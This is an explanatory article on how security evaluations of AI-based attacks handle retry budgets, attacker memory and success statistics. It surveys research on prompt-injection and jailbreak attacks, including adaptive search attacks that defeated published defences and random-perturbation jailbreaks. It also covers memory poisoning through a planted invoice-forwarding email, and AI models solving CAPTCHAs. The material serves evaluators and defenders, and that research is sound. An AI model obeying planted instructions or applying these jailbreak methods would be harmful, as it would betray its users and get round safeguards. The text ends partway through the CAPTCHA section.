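# Attackers that retry and remember: modelling session memory and retry budgets in security evaluations of AI-based attacks

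## What are attempts, sessions, retry budgets and attacker memory?

A security evaluation of an AI-based attack measures how often an attacker using an AI model gets past a safeguard. The safeguard may be conventional, such as the picture puzzle on a sign-up page, or it may be another AI system instructed to refuse certain requests. The result depends partly on the attacker's skill and partly on rules that the evaluator sets beforehand. These rules determine how many times the attacker may try, what it keeps from its failures, what it learns after each attempt, and whether the target keeps any record of the attempts. Evaluations of the same attack on the same target can give very different figures if these rules differ.

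A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell people apart from automated programs. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple attacker that tries to solve one. A script controlling a web browser copies the puzzle's images and instruction, sends them to an off-the-shelf AI model that can read images, and submits the model's answer. The correct answer stays on the server, so the attacker learns only whether it passed or failed. After a fail, the script requests a new puzzle of the same type and tries again until it passes or reaches a fixed limit on attempts.

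An *attempt* is one submitted answer, which the site checks and the evaluator scores. Other papers call it a "round", "turn" or "query". A *campaign* is all the attempts that the script makes at one goal, until one passes or the script reaches the cap. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, calls this a "battle". The *retry budget* is the cap, which an evaluator can count in attempts, queries, tokens, time, money or user accounts. *Feedback* is whatever the attacker learns after an attempt, which here is a single bit.

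A *session* is a period of interaction during which the target keeps context, such as one conversation with a chatbot. A new session starts without that context. The word can also refer to the attacker's memory. The "session memory" that Wang and colleagues test is a record that the attacker keeps during one campaign and loses before the next.

The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attempts or of campaigns in which the attack succeeds. If the script fails four times and then passes, its ASR is 20% by attempt and 100% by campaign. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published studies often leave the definition ambiguous and omit the calculation from their released code. One study they examined reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but the 89% was based on the best of 392 responses for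 each goal and the 31% on a single response. Where the budget matters, a clearer measure is *Success@k*, the probability that at least one of the first k attempts in a campaign succeeds.

### The evaluator's four choices

The simplest budget is one attempt. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) calls the result "single-try ASR" and describes it as the traditional measure. A language model may answer the same input differently each time, so one try cannot show whether an attack nearly always works or succeeded by chance. Larger budgets range from three attempts in some tests to several hundred in others.

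*Attacker memory* is what the attacker carries from one attempt to the next: its own inputs, the target's replies, scores, or lessons drawn from them. A *memoryless attacker* may retry but starts each attempt with no record of earlier ones. A language model normally receives earlier exchanges only if the calling program includes them, so the evaluator can switch this memory on or off. Wang and colleagues test both settings. Their "until-correct" attacker has conversational memory disabled and uses the same prompt every time. Their session-memory attacker keeps its earlier reasoning and submitted answers and may revise its approach after a failure. The evaluators wipe its context before the next campaign.

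That wipe is an example of a *reset rule*, which sets when attacker memory or defender state is erased. The rule can treat the two sides differently. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, restores the agent's environment to the same checkpoint before every attempt but lets the attacking program keep an analysis of why the previous attempts failed.

Feedback ranges from the CAPTCHA's single bit to the target's full reply with a numerical score. It is a separate choice from memory, as *CoER* (2026) illustrates with an experiment on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. With its full history and at most three injections per case, the attacker succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases. Hiding its own earlier attempts lowered the success rate by 2.95 percentage points, hiding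 the defender's changed behaviour by 1.94, and removing all history and feedback by 9.18. The first two losses add up to only about half of the third, which suggests that each kind of record partly makes up for the absence of the other. The test covered one trained attacker, one target model and one random seed, so the exact sizes are weak evidence.

The remaining choice is whether the target keeps a record of earlier attempts. A *fresh-session defender* keeps none. This is the default in Jain and colleagues, whose attacker opens a new session for each attempt but keeps its own notes. A *stateful defender* keeps a record and can act on it. The record can be stored outside the model. For example, a website that counts failed puzzles per account is stateful even if each puzzle is new.

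| Test | Attempts per campaign | What the attacker keeps | What the defender keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | One | Nothing | Nothing | Single-shot accuracy in Wang and colleagues |
| Retry without memory | Up to the budget | Nothing | Nothing | "Until-correct" attacker in Wang and colleagues |
| Retry with memory | Up to the budget | Earlier inputs and results | Nothing | Default setting in Jain and colleagues |
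| Retry with memory against a defender that remembers | Up to the budget | Earlier inputs and results | A record of earlier attempts | Stateful-defender test in Jain and colleagues |

Comparing a single attempt with repeated attempts that use memory changes both the number of attempts and the attacker's memory. To isolate the effect of memory, an evaluator needs a *matched-budget comparison*, in which attackers with and without memory get the same number of attempts. Jain and colleagues ran one with 15 attempts on each side and found a large difference, whereas session memory barely changed the average in the CAPTCHA study.

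### Attacker memory and memory poisoning

Many AI agents have their own memory. Attacks on that memory are a separate subject from attacker memory, but the similar terms make the two easy to confuse. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes an agent's short-term memory, which lasts for the active session, from its long-term memory, which stays in a persistent store across sessions. In *memory poisoning*, an attacker plants a malicious entry, usually in the long-term store.

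*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may save the instruction as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

The attacker in that benchmark acts only once, adding text to a single piece of material that the agent reads. The agent then carries on with a series of ordinary tasks. Each task is a session with a fresh context, to which the agent's memory system adds whatever it retrieves. With one AI model and five memory systems, the planted text achieved the attacker's aim in at least one later session in between 14.5% and 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. Those later sessions are further tasks for the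 victim, not further attempts by the attacker, so the figure doesn't measure how much a retry budget helps an attacker.

One experiment can involve both kinds of memory. Yang and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite the planted text over several rounds, using results from trial runs in a separate environment, and the range rose to between 30.1% and 71.0%. The feedback carried over from earlier rounds is attacker memory, and the attack that used the resulting text was memory poisoning.

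### Fixed attack lists and "The Attacker Moves Second"

Researchers began testing language-model defences against attackers that retry and remember fairly recently. The usual test ran a fixed list of known attack strings against the defence and counted how many got through. Jain and colleagues state that most safety benchmarks still use attacks gathered before the evaluation. Such lists need few resources to run, and a shared list tests every defender on the same inputs.

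*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces the habit to the field's move from image classifiers to language models. Simple algorithms could find inputs that broke an image classifier's defence more reliably than any human, which gave researchers a strong automatic test. The same approach worked much less well on language models. One prominent algorithm, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 queries in all, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (words or word fragments). Without an effective automatic attack, people who proposed defences either reused published attack prompts or ran a generic algorithm on a small computing budget.

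Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, released the paper in October 2025 and later presented it at the USENIX Security conference. It applies a rule from older computer security that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows its design and has ample computing power. In all the attacks, the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them against the defended system, selects the promising ones, updates its approach and repeats the loop.

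The team implemented this loop in four ways. They used a gradient method, which needs access to the model's internals, against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model made five attempts in a row and saw the target's reply and a score after each. Training then adjusted the attacking model's weights across many such runs. The search version showed a language model a selection of past attempts, with their scores and the target's replies, and asked it for new candidates, using up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the target agent's reasoning and actions as it ran.

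Nasr and colleagues note that with only a success-or-failure signal, the search cannot measure progress and becomes close to random guessing. They therefore gave the attacker the target's written replies and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate "critic" model. The website gives the CAPTCHA attacker no such feedback.

The twelve defences fall into four groups. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by marking trusted text or repeating the user's request after untrusted text. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

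For seven of them, the team's results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model can be compared directly on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tasks. The success rates below are measured per scenario, and therefore per campaign.

| Defence (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | ASR, fixed attack template | ASR, search attack with up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
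| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The other five defences also failed. The search attack had a 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign, compared with 2% for the fixed AgentDojo attacks in MetaSecAlign's own evaluation. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it diverted the model to the attacker's chosen task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with an undefended model.

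A low attack success rate on a fixed list may not come from the defence. With GPT-5 Mini and no defence, the fixed template never succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that generates its attacks, reports the same pattern for Claude Haiku 4.5. The fixed attack worked 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence added to that model looked nearly perfect from the start.

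The before-and-after figures cannot show how much of the rise came from retrying and how much from remembering, because they compare one fixed template with a search that could make hundreds of attempts and learn from each. The aim was to find out whether the defences could be broken at all. The contest results also depend on whether success is counted by challenge or by submission. Participants collectively beat every challenge, but only 0.4% of their submissions against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded.

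The results also do not show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because in most of the chosen scenarios the attack could not have succeeded against them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that evolved its strategies over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter in ordinary application code that checked replies before delivery let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

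Later work mostly supports the criticism of fixed lists, though some of the measurements are loose. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on fixed lists had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. The fixed-list rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, which probably widens the gap.

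Fixed attacks are still in use. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, limits its claims to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model, like those in the common benchmarks. It also describes a trial of an adaptive attack tool whose reward signal stayed at zero for most configurations. It rightly does not treat that failure as evidence of robustness, since a search cannot learn without a reward signal.

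### Two meanings of "adaptive"

An *adaptive attacker* changes its next attempt in response to the defence or to earlier results. It may study a known defence and write an attack for it once, before making any attempt, or it may know nothing of the defence and keep changing its input based on the replies. Usage in the literature is not consistent. *RAISED* reserves "adaptive" for an attacker that repeatedly queries the defended model, which excludes a single string written with the defence in mind.

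*The Attacker Moves Second* contains both kinds of adaptation, often combined. For example, its reinforcement-learning attacker received the method section of each defence's paper and also learned from replies. The tests on MELON come closest to separating the two. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack reached 76% using only replies, with no information about this mechanism, and 95% when given the full paper and code. Session memory concerns the adaptation behind the 76%, which draws on replies to earlier attempts, because an attacker who writes one string for a known defence and submits it once has no earlier attempts to remember.

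## How far does retrying alone raise an attacker's success?

A memoryless attacker learns nothing from its failures, but it still gains from a larger budget because every attempt is another chance. The simplest model of this gain gives each attempt the same probability of success, p, and treats the attempts as independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once:

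Success@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 30% and three attempts, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%, so Success@3 is 65.7%. Weak attacks gain far more when they can retry many times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with p = 1%, which succeeds about 60% of the time if it can make 90 attempts. With 400 attempts it succeeds 98% of the time, although each attempt still has only a 1% chance. For small p, a budget of 1/p attempts gives a success rate of about 63%, and three times that budget gives about 95%.

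The expected number of attempts follows from the same reasoning. The attacker makes a second attempt only if the first failed, and a third only if the first two failed, so attempt number j takes place with probability (1 − p)^(j − 1). Adding these probabilities up to the cap k gives the average length of a campaign:

Expected attempts = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

With p = 30% and a cap of k = 3 attempts, a campaign takes 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19 attempts on average. If each attempt costs c, the average campaign costs 2.19c. Since 65.7% of campaigns succeed, each success costs 3.33c on average. This equals c/p, which doesn't depend on the cap. An attacker with p = 1% pays for an average of 100 attempts per success whether it gives up after 90 or after 400. Under this model, a cap on attempts raises the cost of a success only if starting a new campaign costs something, such as the price of another account.

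### Targets of unequal difficulty

The formula describes one goal with one value of p. Most tests cover many goals and report an average, and putting that average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose an AI solver has a 20% chance per attempt of solving half the picture puzzles in a pool and no chance of solving the other half. Its average success rate per attempt is 10%, so the formula predicts a 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% chance of success within ten attempts. If the website shows the same puzzle until the solver passes, the solver will get through 1 − 0.8^10 = 89% of the solvable puzzles and none of the others, for a true success rate of 45%.

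The prediction of 65% would be correct if the website replaced the puzzle after every failure, because each attempt would then be a new draw from the pool with a 10% chance of success. The CAPTCHA test by Wang and colleagues works this way, which lets them calculate Success@k from single-attempt accuracy. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer one particular request, however, has to retry that same request, and each failure makes it more likely that the request is a hard one. If the puzzle is never replaced, the chance of success falls from 10% at the first attempt to 2.4% at the tenth, given nine failures.

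For a fixed set of goals, calculating Success@k from the average p can overstate success but never understate it, because raising p from 10% to 20% increases Success@k by less than lowering p from 10% to zero reduces it. The correct method, set out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), is to calculate Success@k for each goal and then average the results. (Success@k is known as "pass@k" in research on mathematics and coding tests.) The table applies this method to three sets of goals, each with an average single-attempt success rate of 10%.

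| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 10% | Goals spread evenly between 0 and 20% | Half at 20%, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 26% | 24% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 45% |
| 30 | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per goal cannot distinguish these sets. The difference between them hardly matters with a cap of three attempts, but with a cap of 100, one defence always fails while the other holds half the time.

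With half the puzzles unsolvable and a cap of ten attempts per puzzle, the solver also makes more attempts per success, 16 instead of the 10 expected from the average success rate. Raising the cap to 100 increases this to 105, because the solver wastes 100 attempts on every unsolvable puzzle. The cap therefore affects the number of attempts per success when goals differ in difficulty, and an attacker who cannot tell which goals are unachievable has a reason to give up early.

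### Best-of-N jailbreaking

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an AI model to give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) measured what a memoryless attacker could achieve with a very large retry budget. The researchers sent a model 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, trying each one up to 10,000 times. Each attempt made new random changes to surface features of the text, such as capitalisation, and used nothing from earlier attempts. People checked every answer that an automatic grader flagged as a success.

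On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Sending each request once, unchanged, worked on 0.6%. On GPT-4o, the attack reached 89% within 10,000 attempts, and a run capped at 100 attempts reached 50% and cost $9. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the shape of the curve is still instructive. If all 159 requests had been equally hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts would imply a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and the attack would have succeeded on 99.5% of requests within 1,000 attempts, but 22% were still unsuccessful after 10,000.

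On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 randomly varied attempts succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate for 500 repeats of the unchanged text. Repeating the same text raised success very little when the researchers set the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) states that a success rate for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ because of randomness in the attacker's input or in the target and its defences. Without that randomness, every attempt produces the same result, so a budget of 100 attempts gives the attacker no advantage over a budget of one.

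Ordinary randomness in the target's answers can be enough to make retrying work. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to the older model Llama 2 at a common default temperature, and none succeeded on a single try. The team then sampled 100 answers to each request and used an AI evaluator to score how specific and convincing they were. It counted a success on half of the requests. A cruder check for refusal phrases counted all 50, but false positives also build up over attempts.

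The formula still holds with random variations of a request, even though some work better than others, for the same reason that replacing the puzzle makes the average correct. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) shows that if each attempt uses a new variation, only the average success rate over variations matters for that request. If the attacker instead samples many answers to one variation, those attempts share whatever made that variation good or bad, and beyond some point further samples bring diminishing returns.

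### The power law and its explanation

Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly followed a *power law*, in which multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor always has the same proportional effect. With N for the number of attempts, the law is

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where ASR is the share of requests broken within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. If b is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in the budget halves −log(ASR). That would take an attack from 40% to 63% and then to 79%. Fitting the law to the first 1,000 attempts let the team predict the final rates, at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack did best.

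This growth is slower than the basic formula predicts, in which the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that each individual request does follow the exponential curve. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because requests vary in difficulty.

After k attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded on the requests whose p is well above 1/k. The remaining requests mostly have p below about 1/k, so the failure rate at budget k roughly equals the share of requests in that range. In the middle column of the table, p is spread evenly between 0 and 20%, so the share of requests with p below 1/k is 5/k, or 17% for k = 30 and 5% for k = 100. The actual failure rates are 16% and 5%. Ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth of the failures, which is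 a power law with b = 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, in general, the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). When b is below 1, requests are concentrated near zero, where each takes a very large number of attempts to break. The theory also accounts for an exception in the Best-of-N data, where success against Llama 3 8B grew faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request in that set was broken within the budget, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average.

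Biroli disputes that the exponent is fixed. In tests on small open-weight models, which anyone can download, failures declined more and more steeply as attempts increased. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Part of that rise would appear under any of these statistical models, because the failure rate starts near 100% and has to fall from there. The stronger evidence against a fixed exponent is that the measured value never levelled off. Biroli attributes this to difficulty following a log-normal distribution, in which fewer requests have a chance of success per attempt extremely close to zero than a power law requires. Most of the tests added noise to the model's numerical representation of the request instead of changing the text, but a check that did change the text gave the same structure.

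The list of requests also affects the curve at large retry budgets. Earlier research had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli argues that this happens because the test list is finite, 400 requests in this case. Once the budget is large enough for attacks to succeed on nearly every request, the remaining failures come almost entirely from the hardest one, and a single request follows the exponential formula. With a longer list, the change occurs at a higher budget. A sudden steepening at the end of such a curve may therefore reflect the length of the list rather than a weakness of the model.

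### Predicting success at budgets too large to test

Running 10,000 attempts against every goal is expensive, and evaluators would like to infer the result from fewer. Up to the number of attempts they actually made, they can do so without any assumption about the spread of difficulty. If n attempts at one goal produced c successes, the estimate of Success@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

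1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five attempts include that success, so the estimate of Success@5 is 50%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this estimate is correct on average. The estimate is zero for a goal with no observed successes, though the goal may still be achievable.

Putting each goal's observed rate into the basic formula biases such curves downwards, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) confirm in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. In the same example, this method gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%. Averaging all goals first causes the opposite error. The downward bias can be severe at large budgets. For example, if a request has a true p of 0.3%, the attacker has a 74% chance of failing all of 100 attempts. The observed rate is then zero, so the formula gives no chance of success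 at any budget, although the real chance within 1,000 attempts is 95%.

The usual remedy is to estimate the spread of difficulty across all goals together. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit a *beta distribution*, a flexible two-parameter curve between 0 and 1, to the number of successes and attempts on each goal. They had 10,000 recorded attempts per problem on mathematics, coding and jailbreaking tasks, so they could check forecasts from small samples against the real outcome. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The points on such a line are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and small budgets may not show the eventual trend. Kazdan and colleagues also direct more of the test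 budget to the hardest problems, since these determine success when k, the number of attempts, is large. They could not clearly isolate the benefit of this choice on real data, but it helped on artificial data with a few very hard cases.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the beta distribution to jailbreaks. Their preferred estimate starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and extends it to a larger budget N:

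Success@N ≈ 1 − (1 − Success@n) × (n/N)^α

The parameter α comes from the fitted distribution and sets how fast the failure rate falls as attempts increase. If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. The team tested forecasts over that range on twelve combinations of attack, target model and evaluator, and the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut.

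Their data also show that comparing attacks on a single attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that appends trained suffixes beat random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained suffixes on 75%. Feng and colleagues can also estimate the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. In one case they predicted that an attack would need 466 attempts per request to reach 95%, and the true number was 484. Two other forecasts were off by 12% and 19%.

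Tironi and colleagues work with even less data, five or ten attempts per task. They allow a mixture of several beta distributions and add confidence intervals. On a set of 30 mathematics problems with five attempts each, the intervals for success and reliability over 60 attempts contained the reference value for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. The study covered only reasoning tests, so the method's accuracy on attacks is unknown. When the number of attempts already reaches the budget of interest, Tironi and colleagues recommend using the direct count.

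All of these forecasts depend on an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per goal generally determine Success@k only up to k = n, no matter how many goals the test includes. The three sets in the table illustrate the simplest case. All three have a 10% success rate with one attempt per goal, but their success rates at 100 attempts range from 50% to over 99.9%. Singh and Singh therefore ask researchers to report direct estimates separately from model-based forecasts.

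The choice of statistical model matters more the further a forecast extends beyond the tested budget. Biroli compared the log-normal model with the beta model of Feng and colleagues, using the first 100 attempts to forecast the share of requests still unbroken at budgets of up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 and the beta forecasts by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. For attacks of this kind, a forecast at ten times the tested budget therefore has fair support, but one at a hundred times depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

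### Attackers that learn and defenders that react

A more general formula holds whether or not the attempts are independent. If h₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, h₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed, and so on, then

Success@k = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_k)

The basic formula is the special case in which every h equals p. An attacker that learns from its failures can make h rise from one attempt to the next, and this rise cannot be calculated from a single-attempt success rate. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that depend on earlier attempts, including adaptive jailbreaks, and Biroli excludes attacks that refine their input step by step.

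A stateful defender can lower h instead. If it locks the attacker out after three failures, every later h is zero, and an attack with p = 1% has a 3% overall chance of success, however many attempts the budget allows. The basic formula would still give 98% for a budget of 400 attempts.

However, success per attempt can fall even while an attacker is still learning. In the puzzle example without replacement, h drops from 10% to 2.4% over ten attempts for a solver that never changes, because the easy puzzles leave the pool first. The same effect could hide an attacker's gains from memory, so detecting them takes a matched-budget comparison.

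## What did a CAPTCHA study find when the AI solver could retry and remember?

In a CAPTCHA study that first appeared in December 2025, Wang and colleagues compared attackers with and without memory. They calculated how often an AI solver would pass within three attempts if it forgot each failure, then measured how often it passed when it remembered them. Averaged over nine difficult puzzle types, the calculated rate was 21.0% and the measured rate was 24.4%. The measurement covers only 45 campaigns, and some individual types showed larger rises or falls than the average.

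### The attacker and the puzzles

The attacker in this study wants to pass CAPTCHAs in bulk, for example to open many accounts or post spam, and can use commercial or self-hosted AI models. Wang and colleagues excluded attacks that exploit software faults or pay people to help. They also gave the models no tools, arguing that better mouse control doesn't help a model that misjudges where to click.

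The team tested the solver offline by comparing each answer with a stored solution. The test did not cover how a visitor moves the mouse or how quickly the answer arrives, which a live service may also check.

The seven model configurations were GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL. All date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

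The puzzles came from *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a public collection of 20 puzzle types. In the original test, people passed 93.3% of the time and the best AI agent passed 40%. Wang and colleagues dropped two types that did not fit their set-up and corrected some labels, which left 378 puzzles of 18 types, with 10 to 48 of each type. Some types involve counting or adding, and others involve clicking a precise point, choosing pictures from a grid, or matching positions and directions.

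### Success on a single attempt

In the first experiment, each model received the website's own instruction and one try at each puzzle. The average success rate was 42.3%. The second experiment used prompts written for each puzzle type, which spelled out the reasoning steps and specified the answer format. This raised the average only to 43.4%, and most of the improvement came on types that the models could already solve. GPT-5 did best, at 60.7%.

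Wang and colleagues called a type "broken" if the models' average exceeded 40% in both experiments. Eleven types met this standard, including choosing pictures of a named animal and finding a path. Another, Geometry Click, stayed near 30%, but they treated it as effectively broken because better prompts helped. The remaining six averaged below 20%:

- Dice Count: add up the values on a group of dice.
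- Click Order: click icons in a given order.
- Place Dot: mark the end of a car's path.
- Pick Area: click the largest outlined region.
- Patch Select: choose every grid square that contains a certain object.
- Rotation Match: turn an object to face a given direction.

The average across models is a lenient test of a CAPTCHA, because a real attacker would use whichever model does best on that type of puzzle. GPT-5, for example, solved 30% of Patch Select puzzles.

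In a further experiment, the team showed GPT-5 two solved examples before each puzzle of the six hard types. Its success rate rose from 10% to 25% on Click Order and from zero to 50% on Rotation Match, which the team then reclassified as nearly broken. It solved no puzzles of the other four types, although without examples it had solved 30% of Patch Select, 20% of Pick Area and 15% of Place Dot puzzles. The team examined four Patch Select failures, and in each the model described the picture from the example, a street festival at night, as if it were the puzzle. A solver with session memory also has material from other puzzles in its context, so memory could lower its success rate as well as raise it.

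### Retrying without memory

The third experiment concerns the memoryless "until-correct" attacker, which gets a new puzzle of the same type after each failure. Wang and colleagues calculated its results instead of running every campaign. They put each model's single-attempt success rate for a puzzle type, taken from the second experiment, into the basic retry formula. For instance, GPT-5 solved 20% of Pick Area puzzles, so its Success@3 is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The researchers say they checked the method on a subset of tasks.

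If a website allows three attempts, a CAPTCHA type that the solver passes 40% of the time on one attempt has a Success@3 of 78%, and one that it passes 60% of the time has a Success@3 of 94%. A solver that does reasonably well on a broken type will usually get through within three attempts.

Allowing just a few attempts also changes which CAPTCHA types look safe. Wang and colleagues applied their 40% standard to single attempts. If it were applied to whole campaigns, GPT-5 would break Patch Select with a cap of two attempts, Pick Area with three, Place Dot with four and Click Order with five. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue for a much stricter standard in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. They consider even a 50% machine success rate a critical failure and say a robust defence must push the rate close to zero, because one success can be enough to expose sensitive data.

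For Dice Count and Rotation Match, GPT-5's single-attempt success rate was zero, so the formula gives zero at any cap. That prediction is weak for Dice Count because the collection has only 11 of those puzzles. A solver with a true success rate of 20% would fail all 11 about 9% of the time, yet its Success@3 would be 49%.

Retries also weaken the study's proposed defence. Wang and colleagues redesigned the puzzle in which visitors select pictures of an animal, so that the solver must click within 15 pixels of each of the animal's visible eyes. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to zero, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3% of the time and Qwen3-VL 20%. By the same arithmetic, three attempts at fresh puzzles would raise those rates to 55% and 49%. The team ran no tests with people, so its claim that the new puzzle remains easy for them is also untested.

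### Time and cost per solve

GPT-5 took tens of seconds per call on the broken types, and each successful solve cost less than 10 cents. Successes on the hard types cost ten to a hundred times as much. Worked examples slowed the solver further, to an average of 43 seconds per call on the six hard types. Dice Count calls averaged 92 seconds, so three in a row would take over four and a half minutes.

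Wang and colleagues compare these figures with services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. According to earlier research, those services charge roughly 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, take from a few seconds to tens of seconds, and get 80–90% right on the first try. An AI solve costing close to 10 cents would be at least five times as expensive as a human one. The AI costs may be underestimated, because the team left out any hidden reasoning tokens that the model providers did not report.

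Wang and colleagues calculate the cost of a successful solve by multiplying the cost of a call by the expected number of attempts. When attempts are capped, however, this gives the average cost of a campaign, whether or not it succeeds. At GPT-5's 15% success rate on Place Dot, a campaign capped at three attempts uses 2.6 calls on average, but each success takes an average of 6.7 calls.

### Retrying with session memory

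In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues ran real campaigns with the session-memory attacker, which also received a new puzzle of the same type after each failure. They ran five campaigns, which they call "rounds", for each puzzle type, with at most three attempts per campaign.

They report results only for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. They also mention changing providers for Qwen3-VL, whose original host had stopped offering it by May 2026. The change does not affect the figures below because the comparison includes no Qwen3-VL results.

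Besides the six hard types, the test included three from other collections. In Symbol Count, the solver counts certain symbols in a partly hidden grid. In Hole Counting, it finds the shapes with a given number of holes, and in Relation Match, it finds the object that fits a description of its place in a scene. These types were hard for all seven configurations, which together solved 6 of 210 Symbol Count puzzles, none of 140 Hole Counting puzzles and 17 of 210 Relation Match puzzles on a single attempt.

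| Puzzle type | GPT-5, one attempt | Success@3 without memory (calculated) | Success@3 with memory (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click Order | 10% | 27.1% | 20% (1 of 5) |
| Dice Count | 0% | 0% | 20% (1 of 5) |
| Patch Select | 30% | 65.7% | 40% (2 of 5) |
| Pick Area | 20% | 48.8% | 40% (2 of 5) |
| Place Dot | 15% | 38.6% | 20% (1 of 5) |
| Rotation Match | 0% | 0% | 40% (2 of 5) |
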